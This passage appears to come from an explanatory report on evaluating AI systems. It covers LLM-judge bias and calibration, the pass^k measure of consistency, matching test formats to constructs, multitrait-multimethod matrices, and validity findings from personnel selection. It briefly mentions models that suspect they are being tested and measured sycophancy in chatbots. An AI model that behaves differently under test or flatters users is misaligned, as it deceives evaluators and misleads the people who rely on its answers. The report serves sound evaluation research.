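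*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversational benchmark, and then judge all the answers, including their own. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, came last in the panel's average but tied for first in its own ratings. Because the panel was the only basis for comparison, the example shows that Qwen's ratings differed from the other models' but not whose were right.

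Asking more questions does not remove this kind of bias. For GPT-5.2's average score on MT-Bench, the choice of judge contributed a variance of 0.339. The choice of questions, the randomness of the answers and the remaining noise together contributed about 0.016, because averaging over 80 questions had already reduced them.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each grades an equal share of the answers, which costs no more than using one judge throughout. The table shows how often the top-ranked model differed from the panel's choice when each question received five gradings.

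| Use of five gradings per question | Wrong top model |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Judges in rotation, each on a new answer | 20% |

On MindEval, the therapy simulation, a single judge picked a different top model from the full panel in 20% of repetitions, while all three ways of using several judges matched the panel every time. MindEval's detailed clinical rubric may leave less room for taste. Neither rotation nor the full panel can correct a bias that all five LLM judges share, such as a possible preference for long answers.

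### Calibrating a judge against experts

Testers need human experts to find shared biases. The experts independently score a sample of performances, and the testers check how well they agree, since a judge cannot be expected to match experts who disagree. The testers then compare the judge's scores with the experts', adjust the rubric or correct the scores, and test the result on performances not used in the adjustment.

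Even a small sample of human scores can reduce judges' error. In Sunkavalli's study, the judges' typical error was 191 points before correction. Subtracting each judge's average deviation from the human scores on ten essays reduced it to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Most of the remaining error came from judgments about particular essays, which a single correction for each judge can't fix.

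The effect on pass-or-fail decisions can be large. At a pass mark of 600, one strict judge failed 56% of all essays when the human scores would have passed them. Correction with 100 essays cut this to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that should have failed, so it was still wrong about roughly one essay in four. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges is fit to make such decisions alone.

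A high correlation can also hide errors that all run in one direction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote short science answers with known contents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each against a list of ten points. The judge's totals for 180 answers correlated at 0.92 with the true totals, but it credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1% of those present. An answer with five of the ten points would therefore gain about half a point on average, and some answers just below a pass mark would pass. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might have prevented many of them. The same could be true of checklists for medical consultations.

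Testers sometimes try to avoid paying experts by calculating how consistently a judge scores the items of a rubric. Zhu shows that this calculation can't replace experts. Claude's verdicts had an internal consistency of 0.522, and the true, error-free verdicts had one of 0.523. In simulations where the judge's error rate stayed the same, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the internal consistency from 0.01 to 0.68.

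An automated judge's calibration can also become outdated when its model changes. All five version changes in Sunkavalli's study altered how harshly the judge graded, and replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points. Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably. One provider withdrew a judge during the study, which could leave a benchmark unable to compare new scores with old ones. Calibration can also fail when the systems under test change. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index matched human evaluators on older models but was far too lenient with GPT-5.5.

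Some judging tasks are much easier than grading quality. The STAR judge of Taubenfeld and colleagues, for example, matched advice to one of two opposite actions. If a chatbot tells a user to book a trip, the judge only has to recognize that it did. The judge doesn't have to assess how good the advice is, so testers don't need to calibrate how severely it grades, and it has little opportunity to favor models from its own family. A judge of quality has to weigh accuracy against kindness and decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Testers can often break a broad judgment into simpler ones, such as whether the chatbot asked about medication, but a consultation can pass all of these checks and still be poor.

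### Success on every attempt

An average score doesn't show whether a system would succeed again on the same task. A common measure of this is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose system A always solves the same half of its tasks and never the other half, while system B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. Both average 50%, but with two attempts per task, pass^k is 50% for A and 25% for B.

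| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four attempts succeed (pass^4) | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| At least one of four succeeds (pass@4) | 0.50 | 0.94 |

System A's users can learn which tasks to give it. System B is more useful when someone can recognize a correct result and keep trying until one appears, but it would be a bad choice for sending out payments. Repeating a task reveals nothing new about A, so the tester should run new tasks instead. For B, repeated tasks would estimate the average as precisely as new ones.

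*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that pass^k equals the single-attempt rate raised to the power k only if the attempts are independent. Even then, testers have to apply this to each task separately, because the average over tasks hides the difference between A and B. In practice they usually run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight attempts contains no failure, so pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row are satisfied, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight in a row 17% of the time. The formula is accurate on average over many tasks but very imprecise for a single task when k is close to n.

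The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt and 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, it would have solved only about 2% (0.61⁸) all eight times, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time.

Recent models still differ widely in consistency. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim for a simulated customer. Automatic checks accepted any route to the correct final records but rejected wrong, missing or extra changes. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

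| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi K3 is behind Claude Opus 5 by 9 points on one attempt but by 30 points on all 20 attempts, so Opus 5 behaves much more like system A. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to system B, since it solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once. A company that wants to automate refunds would learn more from the last column than from the usual leaderboard score. Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated customer, whose replies could also change between attempts.

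Most comparisons of agents use far fewer attempts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested different combinations of model, budget and other settings on four long tasks. In 42% of cases, the same combination finished a task in some runs and not in others. This kind of variation can reverse a ranking. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared two coding agents by the average of three runs each and found that the weaker one came out ahead in 28–44% of all possible draws. Detecting the largest difference between two agents that used the same model would have taken about 66 runs of each.

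## Which format suits which construct

A test can produce perfectly repeatable scores even if its format gives the system no opportunity to demonstrate the construct. If a chatbot answers every question about bereavement correctly on all 20 attempts, testers still do not know whether it can comfort a bereaved person. They therefore have to choose a suitable format before they work on its reliability, and they can make most of that choice by answering a few questions about the construct.

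### Five questions

1. Does the tester want maximum or typical performance? To find out whether a system can draft a contract, a company should give it good tools, ample time and a clear brief. To find out how the system treats rude customers, the company should avoid announcing that it is measuring courtesy.
2. Does the construct need another party? Reassurance and persuasion do, and knowledge of drug doses does not. If it does, the tester also has to decide whether to score the system's words or their effect on the other person.
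3. Does the construct show in the process or in the product? A client can judge a floor plan without watching anyone draw it. A consultation can end in the right diagnosis even though nobody asked about allergies, so a grader has to follow the conversation.
4. Is the behavior rare? Something that happens once in 1,000 conversations takes thousands of conversations to measure, which rules out paid actors.
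5. What would a wrong score cost? One cheap format is enough for restaurant recommendations. If a mistake could kill a patient, the tester needs at least two formats, with people taking part in one of them.

The table applies these questions to seven constructs.

| Construct | Best format | Format to check it | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Fresh fixed items | Questions built from real records, without answer options | Leaked items |
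| Empathy and communication | Practical examination with human actors | Ratings by real users | Raters reward kind wording that does not help the listener |
| Advice-giving dispositions | SJT with free answers | Coded conversations from ordinary use | The advice changes when the user objects |
| Sustained job performance | Work samples | A supervised trial in the actual job | Tasks that fit in a package differ from the rest of the job |
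| Learning within a task | Games or test-teach-retest | The same test with new rules and another harness | The harness supplies or discards what the system learned |
| Group conduct | Simulated teams | Logs of teams at work | Too few separate teams |
| Rare failures | Auditor models before release | Large random samples of real use | The model suspects a test |

Each check should have different sources of error from the format it checks. A second simulation with the same simulated user and LLM judge would be a poor check on the first because both would contain the same errors. The last row is the least satisfactory because auditor models can find a rare failure but can't measure how common it is, and samples of real use can measure that only after the system has exposed people to the failure.

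### Empathy in a medical assistant

Suppose a hospital is considering an assistant that answers patients' messages. A patient writes that her biopsy letter says "grade 3" and asks what that means. She has asked for a fact, but she is also frightened. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes empathy as a competency that improves both clinical outcomes and patients' experience of care, so the hospital has practical reasons to measure the assistant's empathy.

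A knowledge item might ask how a doctor should begin when giving bad news, with "find out what the patient already understands" as the keyed answer. A correct choice shows that the assistant knows the rule, but not whether it would recognize that the rule applies to Helen's message, because the item's wording reveals that the news is bad.

An SJT gives the assistant Helen's message and asks for a reply, so the assistant has to notice her fear without being told about it. It might explain tumor grades in four accurate paragraphs, or answer in two sentences and ask whether anyone is with her. Experienced nurses might disagree about which reply is better, so the scoring has to allow for that. But the test ends after one reply, so it can't show what the assistant would do if Helen wrote back, "So I'm dying."

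A simulated patient can write that too. She can also get angry or change the subject to her daughter's wedding, and testers can run hundreds of versions of Helen, with different ages and temperaments, overnight. These simulations show whether the assistant keeps adjusting over a long conversation. However, the simulated Helen may calm down after any kind phrase, and an LLM judge may reward the same phrase. A high score could then mean only that the assistant, the simulated patient and the judge, all language models, associate the same phrases with kindness.

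An actor playing a patient can report how the assistant made her feel. If the assistant works by voice, she will notice a long silence after she admits that she is scared, and she can say she is fine in a tone that means the opposite. But she has rehearsed the part and isn't ill, so her reactions may differ from a real patient's.

The real Helen can tell the hospital whether she felt understood. The hospital can also check whether she came to her next appointment, or told the assistant about a symptom she had been hiding. These outcomes are closest to what the hospital wants but the hardest to attribute to the assistant, since Helen may, for example, have kept the appointment because her sister drove her.

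When the formats disagree, the pattern suggests where to look.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Good on the knowledge item, poor on the SJT | The assistant knows the rule but misses the cue | Vary how openly the message shows distress |
| Good on the SJT, poor with simulated patients | The first reply is good but later ones don't adapt | Read the turns after the patient's first objection |
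| Good with simulated patients, poor with actors | It uses phrases that language models reward, or its voice lets it down | Have the same actors type instead of talk |
| Good with actors, poor with real patients | Actors show their feelings too clearly, or patients distrust a machine | Ask patients about trust separately |
| Poor with actors, good with real patients | The real cases were easier, or patients were reluctant to criticize | Match the actors' cases to the clinic's |

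The fourth pattern resembles what happened with AMIE, which real patients tended to rate lower than actors had in earlier studies.

Some disagreement is only noise. Two imperfect measures can't agree perfectly even if they measure the same construct, and the highest correlation to expect between them is:

Ceiling = √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If the SJT has a reliability of 0.8 and the examination with actors 0.5, the highest correlation to expect between them is √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then show good agreement, at about four fifths of that maximum. But calculating a correlation requires scores from many assistants. A hospital with one candidate can only compare that assistant's scores on the two tests, and a result of 80% on one and 60% on the other may just mean that the second has stricter raters.

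A result that shows where an assistant's empathy fails is more useful than an average. If the assistant does well with everyone except angry patients, a hospital can route those patients' messages to a nurse.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Suppose the chatbots that score high on empathy in an SJT also score high on caution. Empathetic chatbots may really be cautious, or both scores may partly measure skill at SJTs. More SJTs can't show which explanation is right. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. It places reliability, the agreement between very similar ways of measuring a construct, at one end of a scale and validity, the agreement between very different ways, at the other.

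Here is an invented matrix for 40 chatbots. The values in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Empathy, SJT | Caution, SJT | Empathy, actors | Caution, actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, SJT | (0.85) | | | |
| Caution, SJT | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Empathy, actors | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.75) | |
| Caution, actors | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | (0.70) |

Campbell and Fiske read such a table by four criteria:

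- Measures of the same construct by different methods should clearly correlate. They do here, at 0.45 for empathy and 0.40 for caution.
- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different constructs measured by different methods. They are, because the latter are only 0.25 and 0.20.
- They should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. Here they are lower. Empathy on the SJT is more closely related to caution on the SJT (0.70) than to empathy with actors (0.45).
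- The constructs should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method the tester uses. This takes at least three constructs to check.

The scores therefore partly reflect empathy and caution, but they depend heavily on the format. Empathy and caution scores correlate at 0.70 in one format and 0.60 in the other, but at about 0.22 when the two traits are measured in different formats. If the scores are similarly reliable, this gap shows how much a shared format inflates the correlation. A tester who used only the SJT would see two reliable, strongly correlated scores and might wrongly conclude that empathy and caution nearly always go together in chatbots.

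Real matrices often look worse. Campbell and Fiske reprinted one from the 1930s that compared schoolchildren's ratings by their classmates with their scores on a word-association test. The ratings for courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The classmates seem to have rated mostly how much they liked each child.

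A test can also fail because it agrees too well with tests of something else. In another of their examples, three parts of a social intelligence test had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another but 0.33 with different kinds of tasks from a mental alertness test, so there was no sign of a separate social intelligence. Tests of emotional intelligence for language models face the same risk, since a generally stronger model may do better on any written test. A bias benchmark whose accuracy score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks has failed in this way.

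The main obstacle to using the matrix on AI is the number of systems it requires. Even with 40 chatbots, an observed correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.67. Giving 40 chatbots an SJT is easy, but examining them all with actors would be a very large project, and no hospital would try 40 chatbots on its patients.

### When scores follow the exercise

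Employers have used assessment centers for decades to measure several constructs in several exercises. German military psychologists developed the forerunner of these centers to select officers, and the US Office of Strategic Services used a similar procedure to choose spies during the Second World War. In a modern center, candidates might do a role play, a presentation and a group discussion. After each exercise, trained assessors rate them on constructs such as leadership and communication.

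A candidate's communication score in a role play usually resembles their leadership score in the same role play more closely than their communication score in a presentation. When Paul Sackett and George Dreher reported this exercise effect in three assessment centers in 1982, critics objected that the centers were unusual. *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings* then reported the same result in two new sets of data and three studies by other researchers.

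*Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024) reviews four studies, covering 19 assessment centers and about 4,400 candidates, that used generalizability theory to separate the sources of variance. The table shows what made up a construct's scores after the researchers combined them across exercises.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| General performance | 32–53% |
| Performance in particular exercises | 23–36% |
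| The construct as it appears in particular exercises (three studies) | 2–15% |
| The construct itself, across exercises | 1–2% |
| Unreliable sources | 11–32% |

Candidates' communication scores would correlate at only 0.14 (√0.02) with a communication skill that is stable across exercises and distinct from general performance, if that skill explains 2% of the variance in the scores. Dewberry concludes that employers should stop using assessment centers to measure such constructs.

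Psychologists disagree about what the exercise effect means. Assessors may form one impression during an exercise and let it influence every rating they give. The effect is then an error, as it is when an LLM judge marks all the criteria of a rubric at once. Good agreement between assessors doesn't rule this out, because two people who watch the same charming presentation can share the same impression. Other psychologists treat the effect as real information. *Exercises and Dimensions are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (Hoffman, 2011) describes their view that people truly perform better in some situations than in others. A manager may be a patient coach and a terrible public speaker, and an average across the two would hide the difference, which is what the employer most needs to know.

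A middle position is that constructs exist but appear only where the situation calls for them, as an extravert may talk constantly at a party but hardly at all at a funeral. The 2–15% in the table could be evidence for this, but Dewberry suspects it is a side effect of the design. Most centers don't rate every construct in every exercise, so a candidate who does well in one exercise gets higher scores only on the constructs rated there.

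Kuncel and Sackett (2014), in *Resolving the Assessment Center Construct Validity Problem (as We Know It)*, object that critics have judged ratings from single exercises, which are only steps toward an overall rating for the construct. They think researchers should examine the overall rating. But the shares in the table already describe ratings combined across exercises, and the construct still hardly matters. Dewberry co-wrote two of the four studies, so is not neutral. Jackson, Blair and Ingold (2024), in *Assessment centers*, introduce a journal issue that includes a proposal to add a new construct, inclusive leadership, so the field has not accepted that constructs matter so little. There is strong evidence that these ratings barely distinguish stable constructs, but it is less clear how much of the exercise effect is assessors' error and how much is real variation in performance.

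AI testers can avoid overstating what a score shows by naming it after the task until they have evidence that the score generalizes to other tasks. "Replies well to frightened patients by text" is a clumsier label than "empathy", but it describes only what the tester measured.

### How well the formats predict human job performance

In personnel selection, a test's validity usually means its correlation with job performance. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-estimates these correlations and concludes that many earlier figures were too high. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the new estimates with those that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998.

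| Procedure | 1998 | 2022 | Value exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Assessment centers | .37 | .29 | .17 |
| SJTs, "what should you do?" | – | .26 | .13 |
| SJTs, "what would you do?" | – | .26 | .11 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

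A validity of .33 means that work sample scores account for about 11% of the differences in job performance. The last column matters to an employer as much as the average, because an unstructured interview may not predict job performance in some workplaces.

Most of the revision concerns range restriction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores are close together, and the test looks less predictive than it would among all applicants. Researchers correct for this using the ratio of the spread in employees' scores to the spread in applicants' scores. With the simplest formula, an observed correlation of .25 becomes .35 if the ratio is 0.7, but only .28 if it is 0.9.

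About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Sackett and colleagues argue that employers had usually hired these people by other means, so their scores on the new test varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would. Earlier analyses had nevertheless applied large corrections for range restriction, taken from studies of applicants. The revised estimates mostly omit this correction where researchers lack good information about the restriction.

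*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) replies that missing information doesn't show that the restriction is small. It cites ratios in the .70s for cognitive tests and in the .90s for personality tests, and older analyses in which studies of employees and of applicants gave similar validities. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, add that a ranking is misleading if only some of its figures include the correction. They also object to comparing methods, such as interviews, with constructs, such as cognitive ability, because an interview can measure many things.

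In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to a 2023 critique by Oh and others, Sackett and colleagues say they support correction wherever the necessary information exists. In *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (2025), Sackett, Berry and colleagues argue that most of the objections from Bobko and colleagues do not concern the Sackett team's rule for uncertain cases. Newer data suggest a lower validity for at least one predictor, cognitive ability. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and estimated its validity at .22, compared with .16 before correction.

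The exact order of the procedures is therefore uncertain, but structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples are near the top in both sets of estimates. All three are usually specific to a job, and Sackett and colleagues take their high ranking as support for sampling the work itself over measuring general traits that seem relevant to it. Combining procedures recovers much of the validity lost in the revision. Across all combinations of one to five common predictors, the average validity was .47 with the revised figures and .51 with the older ones.

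The validity of .33 for work samples as predictors of job performance describes differences among people, and it depends on facts about people that may not hold for AI systems. Someone who can prepare a good set of accounts has usually also learned to ask the client for a missing receipt. An AI system may have the first skill without the second. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on one set of work samples and 2.5% on another, which shows how uneven its skills can be. The underlying question is whether a construct means the same thing in a language model as in a person, which Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence.

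Researchers can follow employees for years, but a company may replace a model within months, before anyone has compared its test scores with its work. Range restriction also affects AI assessment. If a buyer compares only the five leading models, their scores will be close together, so even a good test will seem to predict little about their relative performance. Estimating how well a test predicts AI job performance would require dozens of systems of varying quality doing the same real job, and a record of how well each one did.

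### The same models in different formats

Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide some direct evidence on whether different formats give similar results for AI systems. The table shows correlations from studies that measured nearly the same construct in two ways.

| Study | Construct | Formats | What the correlation compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Quality of math tutoring | Simulated and human students | 27 group averages from nine models | 0.77 |
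| Kocielnik and colleagues | Honesty | Stated intention and behavior | Runs of 11 models | 0.53 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Sycophancy | Stated intention and behavior | Runs of 11 models | −0.07 |
| Schmidgall and colleagues | Gains in psychiatric interviewing | Simulated patients and psychiatrists | 60 scenarios, one trained model | 0.09 |
| Alaa and colleagues | Clinical accuracy | Exam questions and hospital notes | Seven models | −0.06 |

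The results range from good agreement to none, but not every low figure is evidence of a bad test. The last correlation is based on only seven models, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.78 to 0.73. The figure for psychiatric interviewing compares gains, which are noisier than scores, so the highest value it could reach is probably low. The tutoring figure is probably too high because the simulated students' profiles came from the same conversations they were imitating.

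Sycophancy and honesty are the most useful constructs to compare because the same researchers measured both in the same models, recording stated intentions and behavior in separate conversations. The stated intentions were informative about the models' honesty but not their sycophancy. A format can therefore suit one construct and fail for another that seems closely related, so testers have to check each pairing of format and construct separately.

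None of these five results comes with the correlations between constructs that Campbell and Fiske's method requires. Desai and colleagues report them in their benchmark comparison, where a shared format sometimes affected the correlations more than a shared construct did, even though there were no multi-turn tasks. The effect of format might well be larger in a matrix that combined conversations, work samples and questionnaires.

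### What it costs to test one system

Few studies publish their full costs, but their designs allow some rough comparisons.

| Format | Example | Running and grading one system |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed items | HellaSwag, with adaptive testing | 41 questions instead of 5,600 |
| Interactive games | ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with its adapter | $18,817 for 55 games |
| Work samples | Remote Labor Index | Up to $12,000 for 240 projects at $50 each, or $36,000 at $150, plus three human evaluators per project |
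| Work samples | GDPval | About 2,000 hours of expert grading |
| Practical examination | AMIE on video | 15 hours of consultations with actors, plus grading by physicians |
| Observation | AMIE in the Boston clinic | 100 patients, with a physician watching every conversation |

The GDPval figure comes from 220 tasks, with three attempts at each task and three graders per attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons, which took more than an hour each on average. If graders were paid $60 an hour, the grading alone would cost about $119,000 for one model.

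By that standard, actors are cheap. A hundred nine-minute consultations take 15 hours, which costs $900 at the same rate. Most of the expense of a practical examination must come from writing and checking the cases and grading the performances. A tester can spread the cost of the cases over every system that takes the examination, as long as the cases stay secret.

Simulated users reduce costs the most. Dou and colleagues' simulations cost less than 3% as much as their study with people, so a developer could screen many versions of a system with simulations and test only the best with people. If testing a version with people costs 100 units and simulating it costs 3, testing 20 versions with people would cost 2,000 units. Simulating all 20 and then testing the best three with people would cost 60 + 300 = 360 units.

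Whether this saves or wastes money depends on how well the two formats agree. With a correlation of 0.77, the three finalists would probably include at least one of the best versions. If the correlation were near zero, the 60 units spent on simulations would achieve little more than choosing three versions at random.
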